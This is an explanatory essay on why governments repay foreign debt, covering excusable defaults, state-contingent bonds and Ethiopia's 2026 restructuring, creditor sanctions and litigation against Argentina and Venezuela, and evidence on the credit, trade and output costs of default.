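Philip II of Spain could not easily default and find new lenders, because he borrowed mainly from a small, stable group of Genoese bankers who lent together in syndicates and relied on one another. When he stopped paying, they could all stop lending, and he needed their loans to cover gaps between his revenue and his spending. Drelichman and Voth think the bankers stayed united because anyone who lent to the king during the boycott could expect him to cheat them in turn, as in Kletzer and Wright's theory. They reject the older explanations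 that the bankers were irrational or relied on direct sanctions.

So the king faced both leniency and the threat of a boycott from the same bankers. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because the bankers could have agreed to moderate haircuts either because they accepted the king's excuse or merely because they had enough power to refuse anything worse. They also had advantages that most modern bondholders lack. They were few, knew one another and could often judge the king's luck by whether his ships arrived.

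### Do governments default in bad years?

If lenders forgive only the defaults that come in bad times, a government that cares about its reputation should never default in good times. Tomz and Wright tested this in *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?* (2007), using 175 borrowers from 1820 to 2004. They compared each country's output with its long-run trend and found that only about 60% of defaults came when output was below trend. Output is below trend in roughly half of all years, so a government was only about one and a half times as likely to default in a bad year as in a good one. Many governments also kept paying through severe slumps.

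These results are awkward for Grossman and Van Huyck, but the other 40% of defaults may still have been excusable. A government can run short of money while its economy is growing, for instance if foreign interest rates jump or a war breaks out. Grossman and Van Huyck themselves count external threats and discontent at home as bad luck for a government, and national output figures may not reflect either. But the more kinds of trouble count as an excuse, the harder it is to find a default that would contradict the theory.

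Dias, Richmond and Wang found that governments which defaulted after a natural disaster returned to the bond market sooner than other defaulters. This is good evidence that creditors forgive some defaults, because a government can't fake a natural disaster to excuse missing a payment. However, disasters also attract aid, which may help a country recover its credit.

Trebesch and Zabel found that output fell much further after confrontational defaults than after negotiated ones. Lenders and investors may punish a government for the way it defaults. Governments may also be more likely to confront creditors when their economies and politics are already in severe trouble, in which case much of the output would have been lost anyway.

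### Why the excuse must be checkable

Grossman and Van Huyck's theory requires that lenders can verify what kind of year the government has had. Otherwise the government in the example would report a bad year every year and keep both the 25 and its good reputation. Lenders who expected this would lend nothing.

Lenders who can't check why a government defaulted could make every default painful. To keep the government honest in a good year, the penalty would have to cost it at least the 25 it would save by lying. But a government that truthfully reported a bad year would face the same penalty. It would be left with 75, less than the 80 it would have had without the loan. In a good year it would have 100 instead of 105. The loan would make it worse off in both kinds of year, so it would do better not to borrow.

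Milder penalties can work if lenders can partly check the excuse, or if they keep track of how often a government uses it. A government that claims bad luck in four years out of five is probably lying. But lenders need many years to learn this, and they may lose a lot of money in the meantime.

The two sides can avoid the argument by writing the excuse into the contract, as Philip and his bankers did. A state-contingent bond ties payments to a measurable event. In principle, the event should be closely related to the government's ability to pay, outside its control and visible to its lenders. Events that meet all three conditions are hard to find. Economic growth is closely related to ability to pay, but the government's own statisticians usually measure it. Lenders can observe the price of oil more easily, but it may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

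Drelichman and Voth wrote in 2012 that governments issued almost no debt of this kind. It has since become more common in restructurings, often as a "value recovery instrument" that pays creditors extra if the country does well. Paying extra in good times can amount to the same thing as forgiveness in bad times. A contract to pay 25 except in bad years has the same payments as a contract to pay nothing except a bonus of 25 in good years. GlobalCapital's *Ethiopia talks with bondholders collapse on details of VRI* lists recent examples. Sri Lanka's payments depend on economic growth and Suriname's on oil royalties, while Zambia's depend on its exports, its revenue and an assessment of how much debt it can carry. Ghana's bondholders also asked for such an instrument, but its government refused.

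### Ethiopia's attempt to link its debt to exports

In December 2023, Ethiopia missed an interest payment of about $33 million on its only international bond, which it had sold in 2014 for $1 billion. At the time, it was restructuring its debts under the Common Framework, a G20 scheme that requires a country to seek similar relief from all its creditors, both governments and private investors.

On 2 January 2026 Ethiopia announced a deal with a group of investors who held more than 45% of the bond. The Ministry of Finance's *Statement by the Republic of Ethiopia on agreement with bondholder committee* (2026) ties some payments to the country's exports. Investors would swap the old bond for a new one of $850 million, which would cut the principal by 15%. Ethiopia's last payment, due in 2029, would fall from $150 million to $100 million if its goods exports over two years were below 95% of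 the International Monetary Fund's forecast, and to $50 million if they were below 85%. If exports beat the forecast, Ethiopia would pay investors 2.5% of the excess each year, up to $35 million a year over ten years. It could postpone these payments if its foreign currency reserves were too low, and anything still unpaid after two years would lapse.

The contract set the forecast for 2026/27 at $6,938 million, but by January 2026 the IMF already expected exports of $8,485 million in 2025/26. If exports then stayed flat, they would exceed the 2026/27 forecast by $1,547 million. Ethiopia's payment is 2.5% of the excess, which would be $38.7 million. That is more than the yearly cap, so Ethiopia would owe the maximum. Over the two years used to calculate the last payment, flat exports would be about 13% above the forecast, so Ethiopia would get no reduction. Investors were therefore likely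 to receive a bonus, at least at first, and would probably never have to make the concession they offered in return.

The governments that had lent to Ethiopia, in a committee led by China and France, rejected the deal later that month. They later wrote that it would probably have required very little sacrifice from bondholders (Ethiopia's Ministry of Finance, *Ethiopia announces favourable Comparability of Treatment assessment of Official Creditor Committee*, 2026). According to Zawya (2026), they also objected that the export-linked instrument made the two groups' sacrifices harder to compare and could leave them very unequal. Debt Justice, a campaign group, estimated in *Bondholders will be paid 28% more than governments* that bondholders could recover 105.9% of what they had lent, in present value, against 82.7% for governments. The official lenders had foreseen this kind of problem.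 The Governments of Italy and Ethiopia's *Agreement on the Treatment of Debt Service* lets official lenders change their own terms, for example by adding a similar link, if other creditors' state-contingent terms break the rule of comparable treatment.

The bondholders complained instead that Ethiopia's excuse was too generous. The Ethiopia Ad Hoc Bondholder Committee's *Statement on the Conclusion of Restricted Discussions with Ethiopia* (2026) says that exports in the first two years of the IMF's lending programme beat the IMF's original forecasts by 129% and 88%. Most of the committee argued that the IMF had therefore exaggerated how much debt relief the country needed. They also objected that the IMF, itself a creditor, judges how much other creditors must give up. They stood to gain from a lower estimate of Ethiopia's needs, but the export figures come from the IMF's own reports. Both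 sides could see how much Ethiopia exported, but they disagreed about how much it could afford to pay, and so about how large a default could be excused.

In May the government offered a plain bond with no link to exports, and the bondholders refused it. They accepted the same bond on 29 June, after Ethiopia added a warrant, which gives its holder the right to buy a future Ethiopian bond on terms fixed in advance. The warrant will be worth more if Ethiopia's credit improves, because holders could then buy the bond below its market price. This gives bondholders another way to gain from a recovery, although the gain depends on investors' view of Ethiopia rather than on export figures. The official creditors accepted the warrant but kept the right to adjust their own terms if it proved too generous.

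Ethiopia formally offered the exchange on 25 November 2026. Investors would receive $880 million of new bonds, a cut of 12%, along with the warrants and $99 million of missed interest, less expenses (allAfrica, 2026). Ethiopia may pay up to $90 million in cash instead of honouring the warrants. The new bond has no clause that lowers the last payment if exports collapse, so Ethiopia has lost its contractual excuse for paying less and would have to ask for forgiveness again.

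Investors have until 11 December to accept, and settlement is due on 18 December. If holders of 75% of the bond agree, the exchange will bind the rest. The committee that negotiated the deal holds about 45%. On 1 December the rating agency Moody's placed Ethiopia under review for a possible upgrade, according to allAfrica's *Moody's Places Ethiopia's Credit Ratings Under Review for Possible Upgrade*. Moody's will leave the ratings unchanged if the vote falls short.

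## Can creditors force a government to pay?

If a defaulter can save instead of borrowing, losing its lenders is a mild punishment. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, propose that governments pay mainly because creditors can disrupt their trade. If a government repudiates its debt, a creditor can ask foreign courts to seize its cargoes and bank balances, so the government has to ship goods by roundabout routes and hide who owns them. Banks can also stop issuing letters of credit, which guarantee an exporter's payment and allow traders who hardly know each other to do business. Peruvian officials estimated in the 1980s that getting round these obstacles after a total default would cost 10% to 15% of the value of the country's trade. Mexico's finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, said his government had considered refusing to pay but decided that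 this made no sense for a country that imported 30% of its food.

### Paying for safe passage

Suppose a country's exports sell for 100 a year abroad but would be worth only 30 if its own people consumed them. If it ships them without its creditors' agreement, seizures and detours cost it 12 and it keeps 88, which is still more than 30. The creditors offer to leave this year's cargo alone for a fee. The country would like to pay as little as possible, but any fee below 12 leaves it with more than 88, so nobody would believe a threat to refuse even 11.99. The creditors therefore get about 12.

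Creditors get this much even if seizing the goods would leave them only 4 after paying lawyers and detectives. Both sides know that a deal would save the other 8, which a fight would waste.

The fee covers one year's exports, and the two sides bargain again the next year. If lenders can earn 5% elsewhere, a payment of 12 a year forever is worth 12/0.05 = 240 to them, so they will lend the country up to 240. The table shows what happens if the country ends up owing more than that.

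| Debt | Interest due at 5% | What the country pays each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 240 | 12 | 12 |
| 500 | 25 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 12 |

Investors would pay 240 for the debt of 500, or 48 cents on the dollar. In July 1987 they were offering 53 cents for Mexico's bank loans, 55 for Brazil's and 11 for Peru's. Cutting the debt from 500 to 400 would make no difference to anyone, because the country would still pay 12. Bulow and Rogoff therefore thought debtors would gain very little from the schemes then being discussed to forgive 10% or 20% of their debts. If the country's exports vary, a larger debt is worth slightly more, because it lets creditors collect extra in an unusually good year.

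Creditors with a more powerful threat still collect less than they could destroy. Suppose they could destroy 80 of the 100. The country would then get 20 by shipping without a deal and 30 by consuming the goods at home. But the creditors can't seize anything until the goods leave port, so they also need a deal. The two sides take turns making offers while the goods sit in the warehouse, and the less patient side gets the smaller share. If the goods spoil at 20% a year and the country discounts the future at 10%, it loses 30% a year by waiting. The creditors lose 25%, made up of the same 20% spoilage and 5% in interest. They therefore get 30/(30 + 25) of the revenue, or about 55, roughly two-thirds of what they threatened to destroy.

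In general, the creditors' share q of export revenue is the smallest of three numbers:

q = min{h, 1 − v, (k + d)/(2k + d + r)}.

Here h is the share of revenue that creditors can destroy, v is the exports' value at home as a share of their price abroad, and k is the rate at which the goods spoil. The debtor's yearly discount rate is d, and the creditors' is r. The formula does not include the size of the debt, but a debtor that owes less than the formula's result will pay what it owes.

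The second number matters when a country gains little from trade. If the exports were worth 60 at home instead of 30, the country would never pay more than 40 for the right to ship them. If their price abroad then fell from 100 to 80, it would pay no more than 20, and the creditors would bear the whole loss. Bulow and Rogoff think the defaults of the 1930s are broadly consistent with their theory. The United States raised its tariffs in June 1930, many other countries followed, and from early 1931 a series of governments, starting with Bolivia, stopped paying their foreign bondholders. But the Depression also emptied those governments' treasuries, so the timing is equally consistent with their being unable to pay.

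Nobody carries out a sanction in this model, because both sides foresee how a dispute would end and settle at once. This makes the theory hard to test, since a long period without seizures could mean either that the threat was empty or that it always worked.

The threat is easier to see in the American Civil War. *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment* (Weidenmier, 2004) describes how gun contractors stopped giving the Confederacy trade credit because it was behind on its payments. The Confederacy issued cotton bonds in England, largely to settle these debts, and was still servicing the bonds in March 1865, weeks before its capital fell. However, the bonds came to less than 2% of Confederate spending, and Weidenmier concludes that such threats can account for only a small amount of lending.

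### Gunboats and foreign tax collectors

Before 1914, creditors could sometimes get naval help to collect a debt. In *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005) use "supersanction" to mean military pressure or foreign political control imposed after a default. They find that creditor states commonly used supersanctions between 1870 and 1913, when a defaulting government had a more than 30% chance of facing one.

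Egypt suffered one of the most severe foreign interventions over debt. Its ruler, Isma'il Pasha, borrowed heavily and in 1875 had to sell Egypt's shares in the Suez Canal to Britain. According to Robert Kolb's *Sovereign Debt*, Britain then pressed the Ottoman sultan to depose him in 1879, and took effective control of Egypt's finances in 1882 after missed payments and unrest. The Ottoman Empire, which had also defaulted in the 1870s, kept its government but in 1881 handed several sources of revenue, including the salt and tobacco monopolies, to an administration run by its bondholders' representatives.

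When foreigners control a government's taxes, their official in the customs house can take the creditors' share before the government receives any money. Repayment then no longer depends on the government's willingness to pay, as it does when creditors can only make threats. Lenders saw less risk after a supersanction. Mitchener and Weidenmier find that the estimated chance of default on a country's new debt fell by more than 60% on average. In the published version, Mitchener and Weidenmier (2010) add that these countries managed their public finances better and spent no more time in default.

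Tomz disagrees with much of this history. As Tomz and Wright summarise his argument, creditor governments generally did not use or even threaten force on behalf of bondholders. In the most famous case, Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports and shelled its forts in 1902. Kolb presents this as debt collection, but Tomz says the three powers acted over tort claims, which are demands for compensation for injury or damage. Kolb mentions both grievances. A revolution had destroyed a lot of property, and the government had stopped paying its foreign creditors.

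The powers' motives may have mattered less to other debtor governments than they do to historians. A finance minister who heard about the warships off Venezuela might have decided to pay his own bondholders, whatever the reason the ships were sent.

Mitchener and Weidenmier's estimates of default risk come from countries where foreign powers had already stepped in. They are good evidence that lenders trust a treasury under foreign control, as they trusted the British colonies, but weaker evidence that governments elsewhere paid for fear of intervention. Foreign powers may have chosen countries with revenues worth controlling, and some of the fall in risk would probably have happened anyway as the crisis passed.

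Tomz compares creditors instead. If governments paid because they feared force, they should have paid investors from strong states more reliably than investors from weak ones. He finds that they didn't, and that investors lent to countries they had no chance of coercing. This is a better test of the bargaining model because it could detect the effect of threats that nobody had to carry out. Its weakness is that investors could sell their bonds across borders. A government that wanted to stop paying Belgians but not the British would have needed to know who held each bond. It may have paid both because it couldn't easily tell them apart.

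Force probably helps more to explain how some of the worst defaults ended than why most governments paid. Its use continued for a while after 1914, and Bulow and Rogoff list American interventions in five Latin American and Caribbean debt crises between 1902 and 1930. According to Tomz and Wright, both sides of this debate agree that states no longer use military intervention to enforce debt contracts.

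### What a court can reach

Creditors now rely on courts instead. The United States adopted a narrower doctrine of sovereign immunity in 1952 and made it law in 1976, and Britain passed a similar law in 1978. The narrower doctrine protects a state from lawsuits over its acts as a government, but not over commercial acts such as buying and selling goods. Most loan contracts with developing countries soon included a clause in which the government gave up its immunity. *Sovereign Defaults in Court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) studies the lawsuits that creditors have brought since then. Mitchener and Trebesch think that litigation has strengthened creditors and made default more costly.

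Creditors occasionally find something abroad to seize. Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, and the American company Kennecott, which had owned part of them, got exported bars of Chilean copper seized. According to Bulow and Rogoff, Kennecott's compensation eventually exceeded the book value of its entire Chilean business before it sold half to the government. Chile needed to sell its copper abroad, so it couldn't protect it by keeping it at home. Most state property never has to leave the country, and Tomz and Wright find little evidence that creditors have seized assets after defaults.

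After Argentina defaulted in 2001, most of its bondholders accepted new bonds worth about a third of what it had owed them. NML Capital, part of the hedge fund Elliott Management, refused and sued in New York for full payment. It won its cases but found almost no Argentine assets it could seize. In October 2012 a court in Ghana detained an Argentine naval training ship, the *Libertad*, at NML's request. Argentina appealed to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ordered Ghana in December to release the ship.

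NML had much more success when it went after Argentina's payments to the holders of its new bonds, which passed through a bank in New York. The old bonds contained a clause promising them equal rank with Argentina's other foreign debts, and a New York judge ruled that Argentina had broken it. He forbade Argentina to pay the new bondholders unless it also paid the creditors who had refused the exchange, and his order bound the banks that passed the money on. In June 2014 Argentina sent the money for its new bonds, but the bank would not forward it. When the grace period ran out at the end of July, Argentina defaulted on bonds it was willing and able to pay. In 2016 a new government, which wanted to borrow abroad again, settled with NML and the other holdouts for billions of dollars.

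The judge acted through the banks, without seizing any Argentine property. They had to disobey either Argentina or him, and a bank with offices in New York was always going to obey him. His order also helped lenders keep up a boycott. New lenders might have been happy to ignore Argentina's old debts, but they would hesitate to buy bonds if a court might block the interest.

### The auction of Citgo

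Venezuela had far more to lose abroad. It owns Citgo, a Houston company with three refineries, through the state oil company PDVSA and an American holding company, PDV Holding. BIC Magazine's *US judge approves bid from Elliott affiliate for Citgo* reports that 15 creditors are trying to recover nearly $19 billion for defaulted debts and expropriations. A Delaware court has been handling the case since 2017. In November 2025 the judge approved the sale of PDV Holding's shares to Amber Energy, another Elliott company, for $5.9 billion, which would cover less than a third of the creditors' claims.

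A year later, the sale still hadn't closed. Venezuela and Gold Reserve, a mining company and one of the creditors, argued on appeal that an appearance of bias had tainted the sale. The appeal judges seemed sceptical at the hearing in October 2026 (Simson's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale* (2026)). On 30 November Gold Reserve asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and offered $12.13 billion for the shares (The Rio Times' *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (2026)). It argued that Citgo had become much more valuable since the judge chose Amber's bid. Citgo's profit had more than doubled in one quarter, to $2.2 billion. As of 1 December the judge had not ruled.

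Any buyer will also need a licence from the US Treasury. Steptoe's *Crystallex Saga Continues* (2026) notes that the courts have repeatedly invited the administration to comment on the sale and that the administration has declined each time. After nearly a decade of litigation over property in the United States, the creditors still need the US government's permission to collect.

### Collateral and escrow accounts

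Some of Venezuela's lenders had secured a claim on Citgo in advance. In 2016 PDVSA issued bonds backed by 50.1% of the shares in Citgo's immediate parent, a subsidiary of PDV Holding. This put the bondholders ahead of other creditors for that stake. Amber reached a deal with most of these bondholders. Gold Reserve bid more in the original auction but had no such deal, and the judge preferred Amber's offer because it was more likely to close. On 27 October 2026 an appeal court in New York upheld the bonds. Nearly $3 billion of them are in default, according to Law360's *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds*. The bondholders have agreed to give Amber a discount of hundreds of millions of dollars, but their deal ends if the sale doesn't close by April 2027.

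Property that regularly leaves the country can also serve as collateral. Bulow and Rogoff observe that lenders who financed aircraft could stay out of the debt renegotiations of the 1980s because they could repossess the planes. An international airline that stopped paying could not have kept operating, because it would have had to avoid every airport where a creditor could have its planes seized.

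An escrow account does something similar with a flow of money. Suppose foreign refiners buy oil worth 100 from a government each year, and the government owes its lender 12. The contracts require the refiners to pay a bank in London, which sends 12 to the lender and the other 88 to the government. The government could default on an ordinary loan by doing nothing, but here it would have to sell its oil to someone else or persuade the refiners to break their contracts. The lender now relies mostly on the refiners' promises, and courts can punish the refiners for breaking them. But if the government could find other buyers by accepting 5 less for its oil, it would save 7 by defaulting. The account protects the lender only if changing buyers would cost the government at least 12.

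The state where a government's money is held can also shield it from creditors. In January 2026 a foreign power again used force against Venezuela, when the US military removed its president, Nicolás Maduro. On 9 January President Trump signed an order protecting Venezuelan oil revenue in US Treasury accounts from creditors. The White House's *Executive Order 14373* (2026) states that seizures would materially harm US national security and foreign policy, and its *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the order blocks any judgment, lien or other judicial process against the funds.

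### Who pays for the threat

In the bargaining model, creditors collect only if they would gain something by carrying out their threat to seize the debtor's goods. They may gain very little from the seizure, and may even spend more on lawyers than the goods are worth if they expect the nuisance to produce a settlement. But if every lawsuit would leave them worse off, the debtor would know they were bluffing and pay nothing.

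Much of the cost of punishing a debtor falls on people other than the creditors. If banks disrupted Brazil's trade, companies that did business with Brazil would lose money too. Bulow and Rogoff argue that banks and debtors can exploit this by holding out until the creditors' governments put taxpayers' money into a settlement. A state may also place its relations with the debtor ahead of its investors' claims, as the United States did with Venezuela's oil revenue. A threat is therefore believable only if someone can harm the debtor, and both they and any government whose help they need can bear the consequences.

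Tomz and Wright report that in the 1930s Germany paid British bondholders in full but Americans only in part, and had each bond stamped to show where its owner lived. Britain bought more from Germany than it sold there. In 1934 it threatened to take the interest out of what British importers owed German exporters, which would have cost Britain little. The United States was the stronger country, but it sold more to Germany than it bought, so there was no German trade surplus from which to take the interest.

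## How much do defaulters lose in credit, trade and output?

A government considering default compares the money it would save with L, the loss it would suffer in each later year. Economists have tried to estimate L from past defaults. Their main difficulty is that governments usually default when they are already in trouble, and a country in trouble tends to borrow, trade and produce less whether or not its government pays.

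### How long lenders stay away

In the nineteenth century, defaulters could hardly borrow. Tomz and Wright report that Tomz studied 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870 and found that only Greece borrowed while still in default. Greece had stopped paying in 1826, and it got a new loan in 1833 only because England, France and Russia guaranteed it.

It is harder to measure how much credit defaulters lost in the twentieth century. Few governments borrowed abroad after the Second World War, whatever their record, so defaulters looked little worse off than other governments. From the 1970s, banks often renewed loans that governments had failed to repay, partly to avoid setting aside capital against the losses, and these renewals can look like new lending.

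Gelos, Sahay and Sandleris (2011), in *Sovereign borrowing by developing countries*, tried to exclude these renewals. They collected data on bond issues and syndicated loans, which several banks make together, from 1980 to 2000, and counted a government as back in the market only if it borrowed in one of these ways and its total debt rose. On this measure the average defaulter took 4.7 years to return, and more recent defaulters took 2.9. The second figure is probably too low, because it leaves out defaults that were still unresolved, such as Argentina's of 2001. Gelos and his co-authors conclude that a default does not significantly reduce a government's chance of borrowing if the government settles quickly.

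A government's debt can rise even when it receives no money on balance. If it sells new bonds for 3, repays 1 of old principal and pays 2 in interest, its debt rises by 2. It would then count as back in the market, even though it paid its lenders as much as it received. Dias, Richmond and Wang therefore measured net transfers, which are new loans minus all payments on old ones, and counted a government as back once these exceeded 1% of national output in a year. Half of defaulters had not reached that level seven years after their default ended.

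Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, used a looser measure. They counted a government as having regained access to credit in the first year it placed a loan or bond that raised its debt, or received any positive net transfer from private lenders. After 67 restructurings that finally settled a default or debt crisis, governments waited an average of 5.1 years, with a median of three.

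These estimates conflict mostly because they define a return to credit markets differently. The strict measure comes closest to what a government loses, since only a net transfer lets a country spend more than it earns. But it also counts a government as shut out if it chooses to pay down its debts. None of the measures can fully separate cases where lenders refuse to lend from cases where governments don't want to borrow.

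Cruces and Trebesch measure the wait for new credit from the restructuring, and Dias and colleagues measure it from the end of the default. By then, many governments have already spent years without credit. A government that was in default for the median 6.5 years and then waited the median three years for a loan would have been out of the market for nearly a decade. But 77 of the 180 restructurings in Cruces and Trebesch's full collection took place before any formal default, so those governments may not have lost access to credit before restructuring.

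How long defaulting governments wait to borrow again depends heavily on how much their creditors lost. Governments that imposed haircuts below 30% returned to credit markets after 2.3 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for those that imposed larger ones. More than 60% of the first group returned within two years, compared with only 30% of governments whose creditors lost over 60%. After adjusting for other differences between countries, Cruces and Trebesch estimate that a haircut 22 percentage points larger halves a government's chance of returning in any given year.

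### What they pay when they return

Tomz compared the interest rates that 30 governments paid in 1872. Those with a good record paid around 5.5%, while past defaulters paid more than 8%. On a debt of 40% of national income, an extra 2.5 percentage points of interest would cost 1% of income a year. The gap remained significant after he allowed for how much each government owed and how much its country exported.

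Governments borrowing for the first time also paid more than 8%. A default in 1872 seems to have left a government paying about as much as a new borrower, so the 2.5 points may measure the value of a good repayment record.

Studies of the late twentieth century found much smaller effects. In several, a past default raised a government's spread by at most half a percentage point. Cruces and Trebesch argue that these studies went wrong by recording only whether a government had defaulted, so a two-year delay in payment counted the same as the loss of most of the debt.

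They tested this on monthly bond spreads for 47 countries from 1993 to 2010, which included the aftermath of 27 restructurings. When they recorded only whether a country had defaulted, they got the old result, with spreads 2.6 percentage points higher in the first year, 1.5 points higher in the second, and no clear effect later. When they used the size of the haircut, the effect lasted. Each extra percentage point of haircut went with a spread 0.0675 points higher in the first year and about 0.032 points higher in the fourth and fifth. A government that imposed a 40% haircut would therefore pay about 2.7 points extra at first and 1.3 points extra four or five years later.

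In the strictest estimate, which also allows for debt, credit ratings and political risk, an average haircut adds 1.6 points to borrowing costs in the first year and has no measurable effect after that. Larger haircuts still raise costs for longer. A government whose haircut was 22 points larger than another's would pay about 1.1 points more in the fourth and fifth years, and 1.6 points more in the sixth and seventh.

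Tomz and Wright report higher figures from the same research, putting the extra cost at 3 to 4 points for the average defaulter and more than 5 for governments that imposed large haircuts. Some of the difference may come from how fully each figure adjusts for a country's other weaknesses. This adjustment matters because a country that imposes a 70% haircut is usually in a worse state than one that imposes 15%. Cruces and Trebesch compare each country's spreads with its own at other times, which removes the effect of any weakness that never changes, but they accept that the effects of other weaknesses may remain.

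The effect eventually fades. Özler found that governments that had defaulted in the 1930s paid little extra to borrow in the 1970s.

### Is the higher rate a punishment?

Lenders may charge a defaulter more to punish it, or only because they think it is likely to default again. Suppose a safe loan earns 5%, and lenders see a 10% chance that a government will default next year and cost them 40% of what it owes. They can expect to receive 96% of what the government promises, so they have to charge about 9.4% to earn 5% on average (1.094 × 0.96 ≈ 1.05). If they charged 12%, they would earn about 7.5% on average, and the extra 2.5 points would be a penalty.

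If lenders punish defaulters by charging them higher interest, people who hold government bonds for long enough should earn unusually high returns, even after their losses from default. Lindert and Morton found that investors in foreign government debt earned no excess return between 1850 and 1983. Klingen, Weder and Zettelmeyer found that investors in emerging countries' debt earned about the same between 1970 and 2000 as they would have on US government bonds.

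This is fairly good evidence that lenders were only covering their expected losses. But both periods include waves of default that lenders may not have foreseen. Lenders in the 1970s could have charged a penalty and then lost it in the debt crisis of the 1980s. The average return on all government debt may also hide a penalty paid by the few governments with the worst records.

If the higher rate only covers lenders' expected losses from default, it adds less to L than it seems to. The government in the example pays 9.4% when it honours its debt, but it sometimes defaults, so borrowing costs it 5% on average. The extra 4.4 points are a real loss only to a government that intends to pay every time but can't convince its lenders that it will.

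### Why trade falls after a default

A gravity model predicts how much two countries will trade, based mainly on the size of their economies and the distance between them. Rose (2005) used such a model to study governments that had restructured their debts through the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that negotiates jointly. He found that trade between the debtor and its creditors fell below the predicted level. We would expect this if creditor countries punished defaulters with tariffs or other barriers, as in Bulow and Rogoff's theory.

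Martinez and Sandleris tested whether creditors were responsible for the fall in trade after a default by comparing the debtor's trade with its creditors to its trade with other countries. Suppose trade falls by 20% with creditors and by 10% with other countries. A slump at home would affect trade with every partner and could account for a 10% fall, so the creditors' sanctions could account for at most the other 10 percentage points. If trade falls equally with both groups, there is no extra fall to attribute to sanctions. Martinez and Sandleris found that trade fell more with countries that were not creditors. Agronovsky and Trebesch found that debtors' exports to their creditors even rose after a restructuring.

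This is strong evidence that creditor governments did not usually retaliate with trade barriers, but weaker evidence against Bulow and Rogoff's theory as a whole, because in their model the two sides settle before anyone imposes a sanction. It also doesn't rule out that banks damaged trade. A bank that stops issuing letters of credit to a country's exporters disrupts their sales everywhere, including to countries that never lent to the exporters' government.

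Tomz and Wright report that trade credit shrinks after a default. Zymek found that exports fell most in industries that depend on outside finance, which suggests that the shortage of credit caused part of the decline. But Borensztein and Panizza found that the shortage was brief and too small to explain the whole fall in trade.

In the repayment condition, a bank that cuts off an exporter adds to L if it would have kept lending had the government paid. This is true even if the bank stopped because lending in that country had become risky, and not to punish anyone.

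### Did the default cause the slump?

Argentina's unemployment rate reached 14.7% in the last quarter of 2001. Its government defaulted on more than $100 billion of foreign debt in December and let the currency lose about three-quarters of its value. The country's output was far lower after the default than before it, but the currency collapse and a recession that had already begun also contributed to the fall.

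Researchers disagree even about how weak output usually is when a government defaults. Standard models predict that it will be more than 8% below trend, but Tomz and Wright found that it was only 1.6% below on average. De Paoli, Hoggarth and Saporta, and separately Reinhart and Rogoff, used other methods and found large falls in output, though mainly when the default coincided with a banking or currency crisis. Defaults without such a crisis were accompanied by small falls.

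Yearly figures may hide part of the damage. If output is 6% below trend for one quarter and normal for the other three, it is only 1.5% below for the year. Levy Yeyati and Panizza therefore used quarterly figures for 23 defaults. They found that output fell sharply before the default, which tended to mark the start of the recovery.

Defaults can still do harm. Investors who expect a default may stop investing months in advance, so a default can cause a slump before it happens. These losses do little to discourage a government from defaulting at the last moment, because it has already suffered them and can't recover them by paying. L therefore includes only the losses yet to come. But fear of an early slump may make a government more careful about how much it borrows.

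Gornemann compared many countries over time and found that output stayed lower for years after a default. This conflicts with the quarterly evidence of a quick recovery, although an economy can start growing again and still produce much less than it would have without the default. Bolton and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the cause of the output losses most models assume was still unclear.

Default can hurt ordinary people in ways that output figures miss, but repayment can hurt them too. Governments in crisis have often cut spending to pay foreign creditors, at the expense of public employees, the unemployed and the poor. L includes only the harm that default would cause beyond the harm of repaying. Debt relief does not reliably make people better off either. Depetris Chauvin and Kraay studied 62 low-income countries between 1989 and 2003 and found no link between relief and growth, investment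 or public spending. But Arslanalp and Henry found that stock markets in middle-income countries rose strongly after relief under the Brady Plan, in which banks exchanged their loans for new bonds.

### What Argentina's court rulings did to its companies

To isolate the effect of default, a researcher needs something that makes a government more likely to default without otherwise affecting its economy. *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Hébert and Schreger, 2016) uses NML Capital's lawsuit against Argentina, which comes close. Each ruling for NML made a default more likely. The judges were interpreting a contract and knew nothing about Argentina's economy that investors didn't, so their rulings revealed nothing new about it. The government's creditors also had no claim on the property of Argentine companies, so the rulings didn't directly threaten those companies.

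Hébert and Schreger identified 15 rulings from 2011 to 2014. They left out orders that judges gave during oral argument, because Argentina's lawyers might have revealed something about the government's plans at the same hearing. They inferred the chance of default from the price of credit default swaps, a form of insurance on bonds. They then measured how the prices of Argentine companies' shares traded in New York moved as that chance changed.

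Even in the two days around a ruling, other news could affect both shares and swaps. Hébert and Schreger handled this by comparing ruling days with ordinary ones. They assumed that other news was just as variable on both, so any extra movement in the chance of default came from the rulings. Their estimate is

α = (covᴿ − covᴺ)/(varᴿ − varᴺ).

Here α is the percentage change in share prices when the chance of default rises by one percentage point. The variance, var, measures how much the chance of default moves, and the covariance, cov, measures how much share prices move with it. R stands for ruling days and N for ordinary days.

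Suppose the variance is 24 and the covariance is −13 on ruling days, while on ordinary days they are 4 and −1. Then α is the difference in covariance divided by the difference in variance, which is −12/20, or −0.6. A researcher who used only the ordinary days would get −1/4 and not know whether default risk was hurting the companies or the companies' troubles were raising default risk.

The real data also gave an estimate of about −0.6, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of default lowered share prices by 6% and the peso's unofficial exchange rate by about 1%. Between January 2011 and July 2014, the chance of a default within five years rose from about 40% to 100%. Hébert and Schreger estimate that this rise wiped out around 30% of the companies' value. A completely unexpected default would have wiped out 45%, equal to about eight years of their earnings.

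This is the best evidence that default itself can do serious harm, because it doesn't depend on comparing a country in trouble with one that isn't. But it comes from one country and from an unusual default that a court brought about. It also measures what investors expected, and they may have been too pessimistic. Or they may have demanded a higher return for holding risky shares, which would lower share prices even if they expected profits to stay the same.

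Hébert and Schreger also looked at which companies lost most, after allowing for how strongly each one's share price normally moved with the market and the exchange rate. Companies in export industries did worse than others, as Bulow and Rogoff would predict. So did nine subsidiaries of foreign firms, perhaps because investors expected the government to treat foreign owners worse in other ways. Companies that relied on imported materials did no worse than the rest. With so few companies, these differences could be due to something else the companies in each group had in common.

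### Are the losses large enough?

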